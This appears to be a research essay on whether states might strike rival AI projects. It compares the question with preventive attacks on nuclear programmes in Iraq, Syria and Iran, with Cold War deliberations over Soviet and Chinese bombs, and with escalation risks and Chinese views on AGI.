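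An attack on Taiwan would be a poor response to a sudden AI emergency because its effect depends on how early it happens. Based on the figures in the table, cutting off new chips two years before a rival reaches the necessary level of compute delays it by another two years, while cutting them off after that point causes no delay. To slow a rival, Beijing would therefore have to start a war that could draw in the United States, based on an AI forecast that most experts would dispute. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect political considerations to matter most in any decision about Taiwan. They list several reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy, corruption in the military and the possibility that Beijing thinks talk of AGI is overblown.

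War can also harm chip production without any attack on a factory. The Takshashila Institution reports that the war with Iran disrupted supplies of helium and bromine, as well as energy shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and that this affected production of advanced chips and memory in Taiwan and South Korea in the short term.

A war over Taiwan could begin for political reasons and later become a war over AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, describes a scenario in which American or Chinese leaders recognise the importance of AGI during the fighting and attack each other's factories and data centres, which might delay AI on both sides. Strikes on AI projects seem more likely to start this way than as a surprise attack in peacetime, because leaders already at war have less to lose by adding data centres to their targets, as Iran did.

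## Force against nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran

Several governments have bombed a rival's nuclear programme to stop it from succeeding, but none has yet bombed a rival's AI project for that reason. The strikes on nuclear programmes are the best available evidence of when leaders choose preventive force, how much time it gains them and how the target country responds.

### How states enforce nuclear nonproliferation

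The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. India and Pakistan have since built nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have had one before the treaty existed.

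The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks whether members keep the promise. Countries must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit the sites, measure the uranium and plutonium, and install cameras. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. But the five nuclear powers are the Council's permanent members and each has a veto, so the Council cannot punish any of them.

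Enforcement against other countries can also depend on avoiding a veto. In September 2025 European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran through "snapback", a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that no permanent member of the Security Council could block. The sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad and halt arms deals, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*.

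Some states have used force without the UN Security Council's approval. The UN Charter allows self-defence, but few governments accept that this covers a threat that may be years away. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

### The Osirak raid

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor called Osirak. A running reactor produces plutonium, which a country can extract and use in a bomb. Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

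Israel tried covert methods before it bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Israeli agents blew up reactor parts at a French factory in April 1979 and may have murdered three engineers who worked for Iraq. Iran, which was at war with Iraq, bombed the site in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, with no Israeli casualties. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) reports that ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died.

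Israel had a deadline for striking Iraq's reactor, because bombing it after it had started running would have spread radioactive fallout across Baghdad (Air Force Magazine, 2012). Waiting for better evidence that Iraq was making a bomb might therefore have meant losing the chance to strike.

The evidence in 1981 was poor. Israel estimated that the reactor could make 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, France 4, and Iraq 2. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram, or up to 10 if Iraq surrounded the core with extra uranium, a step that inspectors or the French would probably have noticed. Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. Reiter doubts that Iraq could have collected that much in secret. Diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, with French technicians on site every day. France could also have stopped supplying fuel. Governments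 disagreed this much about a reactor whose design was known, and their estimates of what a rival's AI laboratory could achieve would probably vary much more.

### Whether the raid increased Iraq's effort

After the raid, Saddam freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and put him to work on a secret programme. Reiter reports that it grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq kept inspectors away from the new work, and Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse the programme's buildings.

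Using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the Osirak raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". She describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted in CNAS 2012). She also finds that the raid forced Iraq to switch from extracting plutonium to enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult route. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

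Jeremy Tamsett, as cited by Reiter, argues that Iraq's switch to enrichment was decisive. Enrichment raised engineering and supply problems that Iraq had not solved by 1991, when it faced the United States and its allies in the Gulf War. Former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. There is also some evidence that Saddam already wanted a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam ordered one in December 1979, although other Iraqis and a former weapons inspector have called Hamza unreliable.

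Reiter replies that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists still had not solved several design problems. A former inspector estimates that Iraq could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 without the Gulf War.

There is strong evidence that Iraq tried harder to build a bomb after the raid. The evidence that the raid caused this is good but less certain, since Iraq was also fighting Iran and had other reasons to want a bomb. Saddam brought Jafar back within three months of the raid and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression. Tamsett may be right that plutonium would have been easier if Iraq could have evaded the inspectors, but Reiter gives good reasons to doubt that it could. Iraq lost the programme because Saddam invaded Kuwait, not because of the raid, and Israel could not have counted on that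 invasion in 1981.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that an attack's effect depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country partway there might give up or rebuild. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and its officials and scientists have invested too much to give up, so an attack may speed up its pursuit of a bomb. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

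### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

In 1991 an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's nuclear sites during a Security Council-authorised war to free Kuwait. The bombing destroyed the installations the coalition knew about, but UN inspectors then found a huge weapons programme that Western intelligence had missed (Betts 2006, *The Osirak Fallacy*). The inspectors did much more than the bombing to dismantle it.

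Later attacks were partly meant to support the inspectors. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again, though Fuhrmann finds that only one of the targets was related to nuclear weapons.

In 2003 American and British intelligence made the opposite mistake, and the two governments invaded Iraq partly because they believed that Saddam had restarted his nuclear programme. Inspectors had returned the previous year and found no evidence that he had, and American investigators later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991. Inspections had worked, but the two governments did not trust them. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and occupation.

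### Al-Kibar, 2007

Syria built a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help and kept it secret from the IAEA. Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could easily have done so, but that attacking a country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel then destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before it began operating.

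Syria did not retaliate. It bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to avoid a war. The raid was the most successful of the attacks. Syria depended on foreign help and never rebuilt its one reactor, which fits Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis about countries at an early stage of a nuclear programme. Within a few years Syria was in a civil war, and Islamic State held the area around al-Kibar for part of it.

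### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was much further along. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent that weapons usually need. On 12 June, the day the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked the next day, before inspectors could visit the plant. The United States joined the war and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran said the 12-day war killed more than 1,000 of its people, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

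The strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb, according to American intelligence estimates reported in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. President Trump went further and said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. Both estimates start from a decision by Iran to build a bomb, so they do not predict when it will have one.

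The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended without a deal. American forces mostly attacked conventional military targets and Iran's leadership, while Israel also hit nuclear sites. After two months, the American estimate of nine months to a year had not changed. Iran retaliated by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and by attacking Amazon's data centres. A truce in April stopped the heaviest fighting, but there was still no peace agreement in mid-November.

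The next table draws on the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme*. For the uranium, it also draws on an IAEA report of 13 November, as described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

| Part of the programme | Damage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60% | Much of it is probably buried in tunnels at Isfahan | 440.9 kg, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment |
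| Lower-enriched uranium | Unknown | 8,599.6 kg, location unknown |
| Centrifuges | Strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 in use | Nearly 4,000 that were not running, and any at secret sites |
| Plants for making uranium gas and metal | Strikes destroyed the main ones, at Isfahan | Iran could build new ones, and existing laboratories might make metal |
| Scientists | Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 | Many others with the same training |

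Because of the strikes, the outside world also knows much less about the programme. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day. They went to the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but they still cannot say where the uranium is. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear*, reports that they have never confirmed the location of the new Isfahan plant. Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack. In September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

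Iran's intentions are even harder to establish. The IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme before the 2025 war, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) argues that Iran was quietly moving closer to a weapon without rushing to finish one, because its leaders feared that revealing their progress would invite an attack. Both could be true, since a few people studying bomb design would leave little for inspectors to find.

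Two wars have given Iran a stronger motive to get a bomb, and more reason to fear that its enemies would catch it trying. *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert, said in November that the strikes had caused a significant delay but that Iran could still rebuild. Iran denies wanting a bomb and is not known to have built one, so Braut-Hegghammer's warning that an attack could speed up its pursuit of a weapon remains unproven. She was right, however, that bombing can leave outsiders knowing less about a programme.

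### When states attack nuclear programmes

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested statistically which conditions made this more likely.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that three factors were associated with the use of force against nuclear programmes: past fighting between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country, and sharply different foreign policies. Their main estimate for past fighting is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers later got the same number from the original data and code. The plausible range is about 0.9 to 4.8, so past fighting almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

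Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of retaliation and the fear of international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers, but individual cases suggest otherwise. India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and held back partly because it feared condemnation. The United States decided against bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military losses. Governments may still plan attacks when they fear the consequences, but then decide not to carry them out.

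In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the media implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. The forecast turned out badly, but the order of events fits their theory that direct fighting between two countries makes such an attack more likely.

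They also studied how well 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 worked. The few peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attacker has the weakest legal case.

These findings suggest that an American attack on China's AI projects is more likely than a Chinese attack on American ones. China has an autocratic government, and Fuhrmann notes that none of the strikes on countries without nuclear weapons targeted a democracy. But most of the attackers in recent decades were democracies that distrusted dictators, and China's leaders might distrust an American government just as much. The United States and China have not fought a war since Korea.

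### How AI projects differ as targets

A frontier data centre is easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, which can be built inside a mountain, but progress inside the data centre is harder to judge. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and did so regularly in Iran before the 2025 war, but no international agency inspects AI companies.

Nuclear and advanced AI projects both depend on scarce equipment. Only a few countries can make good centrifuges or advanced chips, and a supplier's refusal can do lasting damage. France declined to rebuild the Osirak reactor, for example, and Iraq never replaced it. Model weights are more like Iran's uranium, a small and valuable stock that may survive the destruction of everything around it. But unlike uranium, weights can be copied, so a company can keep backups elsewhere.

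The cases also differ greatly in the number of important sites. Israel had to destroy one reactor in Iraq, Osirak, and one in Syria. The 2025 attacks on Iran hit seven nuclear facilities and left 13 untouched, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*, and set the programme back by only about six months. An American or Chinese AI project would be more like Iran's programme, since destroying most of either country's compute would require hitting dozens of targets. The closest AI equivalent of Osirak is the cluster of chip factories in Taiwan, but the whole world depends on them.

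Separating civilian from military use is difficult for nuclear technology and harder still for AI. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, calls the technology for nuclear weapons and nuclear energy "indistinguishable". But governments can set limits on the fuel. The 2015 deal held Iran to 3.67 percent enrichment, and France tried to give Iraq fuel enriched to about 7 percent instead of 93. No similar number separates civilian from military AI. The same model can fix a bank's software or find flaws in a power grid, and the same chips can serve hospitals or train a new model. A state that bombed a data centre would also cut off civilian services, and it could not point to a limit that its rival had crossed. It also could not claim to be enforcing a treaty against building superintelligence, because there isn't one yet.

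The nuclear record does apply to the timing and aftermath of an attack. An early strike is more effective, but the evidence of danger is weakest then. States that know how to rebuild after an attack often do so in secret, and the attacker may no longer be able to monitor them. The United States and China are as advanced in AI as any country, so if Braut-Hegghammer's hypothesis is right, an attack would be more likely to make either of them try harder than to make it give up.

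None of the targets in Iraq, Syria or Iran belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. Iraq did attack a nuclear-armed state when it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but this was during the Gulf War, and the missiles missed by a wide margin. When Israel bombed Osirak, its leaders knew that Iraq could not destroy Tel Aviv in return. Chinese leaders would have no such assurance about Beijing if they bombed a data centre in Tennessee, and American leaders would have the same worry about their own cities if they bombed one in Inner Mongolia.

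## Attacks considered against the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes

During the Cold War, American officials discussed attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large nuclear arsenal, and later discussed destroying China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites. None of these cases led to an attack. They are a better guide to a contest over AI than the raids on Iraq, Syria and Iran, because the target was a great power that could fight back on a large scale.

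### The American debate about the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew this would not last. The American lead would be worth less every year, so anyone tempted to use it had a reason to hurry. The historian Marc Trachtenberg refers to this shrinking advantage in the title of his study of the years after 1949, *A "Wasting Asset"*.

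Gentile, in an essay on American war planning between 1945 and 1950, writes that the idea of striking an enemy who seemed to threaten a strategic air attack became widespread. But striking first offended a strong American ideal, and leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it, so the documents may understate how many leaders favoured it.

American forces were also weaker than their planners believed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans* describes one plan to cripple Soviet industry with B-29 bombers flying from Britain, Italy, India and China. The planners expected to lose up to 35 percent of the bombers. Nobody had given them reliable figures on the atomic stockpile, so they assumed they would have plenty of bombs, but the United States had only nine. The plan was meant to answer Soviet aggression, but a preventive war would have depended on the same bombers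 and bombs. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Meanwhile, the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe.

The first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, made the question urgent. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or hiding bombs on merchant ships. In August 1950 the Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

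President Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than he admitted in public. In September 1953, a month after the Soviets tested a thermonuclear device, he wrote to his secretary of state that Americans might have to consider whether they owed it to future generations to start a war at the best moment. The next year, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested considering whether to deliberately bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The Army's chief of staff objected that this went against the nation's principles. Eisenhower asked his officers what anyone would do with a ruined and starving Russia after winning. By the end of 1954, the United States had officially rejected preventive war.

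### American plans against China's programme, 1960–1964

Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale nuclear programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that Kennedy looked for ways to prevent it. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable" and wanted the United States to be ready to act. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities.

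In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon a long list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. It included sabotage, a naval blockade, air attacks on nuclear plants, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, nevertheless called open military force "unrealistic", because China might sign the ban and then break it, and a unilateral attack could easily lead to retaliation and escalation. The Chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between a wider war and China quickly giving in.

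Kennedy's advisers therefore approached Moscow, which had quarrelled with China and withdrawn its help from the Chinese programme. In May, Bundy proposed private talks to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who complained instead about an American plan to give West Germany a part in a NATO nuclear force. A Pentagon official then drafted a series of joint steps that began with Soviet persuasion and ended with American and Soviet air strikes. Kennedy even raised the possibility of giving up the NATO force. In July he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested and told Harriman that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because countries without them shouted the loudest.

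Some of this discussion stayed out of the official record for decades. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting in June 1963. In it, Foster mentions an "accidental drop" on the Chinese plants. The State Department's published record omits that passage.

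The administration kept planning after Khrushchev's refusal. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to Baotou, a nuclear site deep inside China, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba two years earlier. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

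The most thorough case against an attack came from Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department. In a study of October 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could reach China, while China could not reach the United States, and Chinese leaders mainly wanted to deter attacks on their own territory. The following April he examined four methods:

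- **American bombing** would take too many flights to destroy the sites completely.
- **Bombing by Taiwan** was beyond its air force, and the United States could not convincingly hide its help.
- **Sabotage by agents already in China** was impossible because there were no suitable agents.
- **A parachute raid from Taiwan** by about 100 men could do great damage but would not destroy a whole plant.

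Johnson did see advantages in an attack, such as possibly removing India's immediate reason to build a bomb. But even a successful attack would delay China's programme by only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. The United States might also have missed some of the sites, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. He thought covert action was the most politically feasible choice, provided the United States could deny involvement, but he preferred to reserve it for responding to open Chinese aggression.

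American intelligence was worse than Johnson knew. In an estimate published as the State Department's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), the CIA and other agencies admitted that they had too little information to judge the programme's current state. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought that Baotou contained the reactor to make it, but China was using enriched uranium from Lanzhou. Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant was unfinished and might never work, but by January 1964 it had produced usable material. Destroying Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant standing. As late as August 1964, analysts did not expect a test before the end of the year.

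On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, who was running for election as the candidate of peace, accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's first nuclear test go ahead. They ruled out an unprovoked American attack but were still willing to discuss a joint one with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy approached Dobrynin again. Dobrynin replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. The test took place on 16 October.

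It is unclear how close the United States came to attacking. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, though Burr and Richelson say he may only have been asking for more analysis. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as talk without serious planning. The Joint Chiefs' bombing plan shows there was some serious planning, but the documents do not show that either president decided to use it. Kennedy was much keener on the idea than Johnson, and nobody can know what he would have done if he had lived until the test was near.

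### Soviet threats to Chinese nuclear sites in 1969

By 1969 China had been testing nuclear weapons for almost five years, including a hydrogen bomb in 1967. In March 1969, Chinese troops fired on a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 50 Soviet soldiers. More fighting followed, including a bloody clash on the Xinjiang border on 13 August.

Five days after that clash, Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. Burr (2001), who published the official's record of the conversation along with other American documents on the crisis, leaves open whether Davydov was testing a real plan or trying to frighten China. Other Soviet officials talked about nuclear weapons, including a general in Tehran who said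 that Moscow would not hesitate to use them if China attacked with major forces.

American officials disagreed about the danger. The State Department called Davydov's question a "curiosity" and put the chance of a Soviet attack at less than 50 percent. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Maurice Schumann, the French foreign minister, thought Moscow wanted to scare China into negotiating.

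Soviet leaders had good reasons to hold back. China's premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through a Pakistani visitor that China would answer a Soviet attack with a war that would "know no boundaries". American specialists on the Soviet Union doubted that a surgical strike could permanently remove the Chinese threat, and academic advisers to the State Department said an attack could inflame Chinese nationalism and strengthen Mao. China also kept developing its weapons during the crisis, and carried out its first underground nuclear test on 22 September. Kissinger told Nixon the test was a sign of technical progress, according to the State Department's history of the period.

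The threats pushed China to negotiate. Zhou met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September, and China agreed to border talks and dropped its earlier demand that Moscow call the old border treaties unequal. CIA analysts concluded that Beijing had "flinched". But China kept its nuclear weapons, and fear of the Soviet Union encouraged it to improve relations with the United States. A threat to attack a rival's AI project might likewise lead to talks without ending the project, and might push the rival towards the threatening state's enemies.

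### What held leaders back

The reasons for restraint were similar in all three cases, but their importance varied. The Soviet column is based on outsiders' judgments at the time, because the American documents cannot show what the Soviet leadership decided in private.

| Reason | United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–1954 | United States against China, 1963–1964 | Soviet Union against China, 1969 |
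|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Invasion of Western Europe, and later nuclear attacks on American cities | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases in Asia | A huge land war, and possibly nuclear attacks |
| Doubtful success | Bombing might not defeat the country | Poor intelligence and a delay of only four or five years | No permanent removal of the threat |
| Other countries | Exposed allies in Europe | Soviet refusal to take part | No American approval |
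| Moral objection | Important to some senior leaders | Mostly concern about what others would think | Unknown |
| Living with the new power | Deterrence seemed possible | Experts expected China to be cautious | Negotiation was still possible |

Johnson held back from attacking China's nuclear programme in large part because an attack had a low chance of lasting success and acting alone would have been politically damaging. China could not reach the United States with nuclear weapons in 1964, so fear for American cities cannot explain his decision. Both of his reasons would apply to an attack on an American or Chinese AI project, and the attacker would also risk nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

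Finding a partner would be harder in a contest over AI. In 1963 the United States looked to the Soviet Union for help against China, and in 1969 the Soviet Union wanted to know how the United States would react. In a conflict over AI between China and the United States, neither could ask the other for approval, and Russia would be the only other nuclear superpower left to ask. Russian approval would do little to protect China from American retaliation.

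Kennedy's interest in using anonymous aircraft and commandos from Taiwan also fits the expectation that a state would start with covert sabotage. Leaders were more willing to consider force when they thought someone else might get the blame.

### Whether these refusals tell us much about AI

Three refusals are very little evidence, since even if leaders usually chose to attack, three in a row could refuse by chance. The cases are also not independent, because the later leaders knew how the earlier ones had ended.

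A deeper objection is that leaders might fear superintelligence far more than they feared a rival's bomb. A state that let its rival build nuclear weapons could still protect itself with its own arsenal. If superintelligence gave one state permanent control over the others, they would have no comparable protection, and the last reason in the table would no longer apply.

Cold War threats looked grave to the leaders who faced them. Kennedy called a nuclear China a "menacing situation". Soviet hydrogen bombs would let Moscow destroy American cities, about as serious a threat as any government has faced, yet Eisenhower decided against war while the United States still had a large advantage. The Chinese case also shows that leaders can greatly overestimate what a rival will do with a new weapon. Robert Johnson's calmer forecast proved much more accurate than Kennedy's.

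A leader also has to weigh the size of the threat against the harm from a nuclear war. Suppose a leader thinks that a strike would remove only a quarter of the danger from a rival's AI and has a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. If nuclear war and permanent subjection are equally bad, the strike makes sense only if the chance of subjection without it is above 40 percent, since a quarter of 40 percent equals the 10 percent risk of war. If subjection is four times as bad as nuclear war, the threshold falls to 10 percent.

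The objection is therefore strongest for leaders who would rather risk destruction than live under a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to gamble on building unsafe AI. The same attitude could lead them to gamble on a strike. But the slogan was popular during some of the years when American presidents decided against preventive war, so leaders who repeat such slogans may be more cautious than their words suggest.

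### The Cuban missile crisis as a precedent

Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would fight over AI, but they cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Kennedy considered bombing the sites and invading the island, but chose a naval blockade. He later told an aide that he had put the chance of war between one in three and one in two. Khrushchev removed the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

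The Cuban missile crisis supports the argument by Rendall and colleagues in one respect. The Soviet Union already had some missiles on its own territory that could reach the United States, so those in Cuba would have increased the threat without giving Moscow a decisive advantage. If Kennedy accepted such a large risk over a moderate change in the balance of power, a future leader might accept at least as much to prevent permanent subjection.

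However, Kennedy had unusually clear evidence of the threat. He could show other governments photographs of weapons 150 kilometres from Florida. Photographs could not show the danger of an AI project in the same way, so a Chinese or American leader who demanded that the other side shut down its data centres would have trouble explaining why. Even with his evidence, Kennedy rejected an immediate strike and chose a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. The crisis is better evidence that leaders will take risks to coerce a nuclear-armed rival than that they will bomb one.

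A blockade of an AI project is also harder to picture. Restrictions on chip exports are the nearest equivalent, but they work slowly. In a crisis that seemed likely to last only weeks, a leader might have fewer options short of a strike than Kennedy had.

Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if there were clear evidence of an intelligence explosion. Such evidence would remove much of the doubt about the threat and give the attacker its strongest reason to act. But a strike that late would have some of the worst odds of success, because it would do little to slow the rival.

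### How a limited strike could still escalate

An attack meant to destroy only a few data centres could be mistaken for the start of a major war. Robert Johnson saw the same risk in 1964, when he considered bombing China's nuclear sites as part of a limited war. The sites were so deep inside the country that the attack would need many bombers, and he thought Beijing or Moscow could easily misread its purpose.

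The same problem would arise with data centres far from the coast. The attacker might first have to destroy radars and air defences, which could also protect nuclear forces. It might use missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and the defender would not know which until they landed. If a cyberattack also disabled some of the defender's communications, the defender's leaders might fear that their nuclear forces were the next target.

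That fear could be especially strong in a conflict over AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The trailing state could see an attack on its data centres as preparation to neutralise its deterrent. It might then put its missiles on alert or move its submarines, and the leading state could mistake those precautions for preparations to attack.

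Retaliation could also widen the war even if both governments understood the first strike correctly. If China destroyed an American data centre and the United States bombed the missile base that launched the attack, Washington might think this proportionate, while Beijing might see an attack on its armed forces and on Chinese soil. China would then have to retaliate or accept that the United States could bomb its missile bases without reprisal.

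Subordinates can act in ways their leaders never intended. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without approval from Moscow, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. In June 1969 an American official warned a Soviet diplomat that "some junior lieutenant" might turn the border fighting into something much larger.

AI could leave less time to correct such mistakes. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would speed up the automation of warfare, and that some states might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. They note that several governments have given assurances that they will not, but that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of the decision. They add that the superpowers took decades to develop ways of managing nuclear crises, and that no equivalent exists for a crisis involving AI more advanced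 than people.

Escalation after a strike is far from certain. China and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons in 1969, and they fought several bloody clashes without a general war. But the clashes were mostly over remote border areas, and each side could stop without losing anything vital. A government would find it harder not to retaliate for a strike on a project it considers essential to its survival.

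The attacker would also find it hard to stop after one strike. A long delay would require attacks on chip factories or repeated attacks on new data centres. After the second or third round of bombing, the victim would have little reason to believe the war was limited.

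## China as attacker and as target

China fits the theory of preventive attack better than any other state. It is behind in AI and can't be confident of winning, but it is close enough to the frontier to understand what it might lose. However, the theory also requires that China's leaders see American AGI as a threat to their survival, and there is little public evidence that they do.

### Whether Beijing fears American AGI

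Official Chinese policy is mostly about putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for combining AI with industry, upgrading traditional sectors and coordinating the construction of computing infrastructure, according to an official account quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. The government's "AI Plus" plan, published that August, aims for the use of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but sets no date for AGI.

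Chinese documents mention AGI, but the term they use is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that answers all sorts of questions. The Politburo's call can therefore be read as a national commitment either to AGI or to better chatbots.

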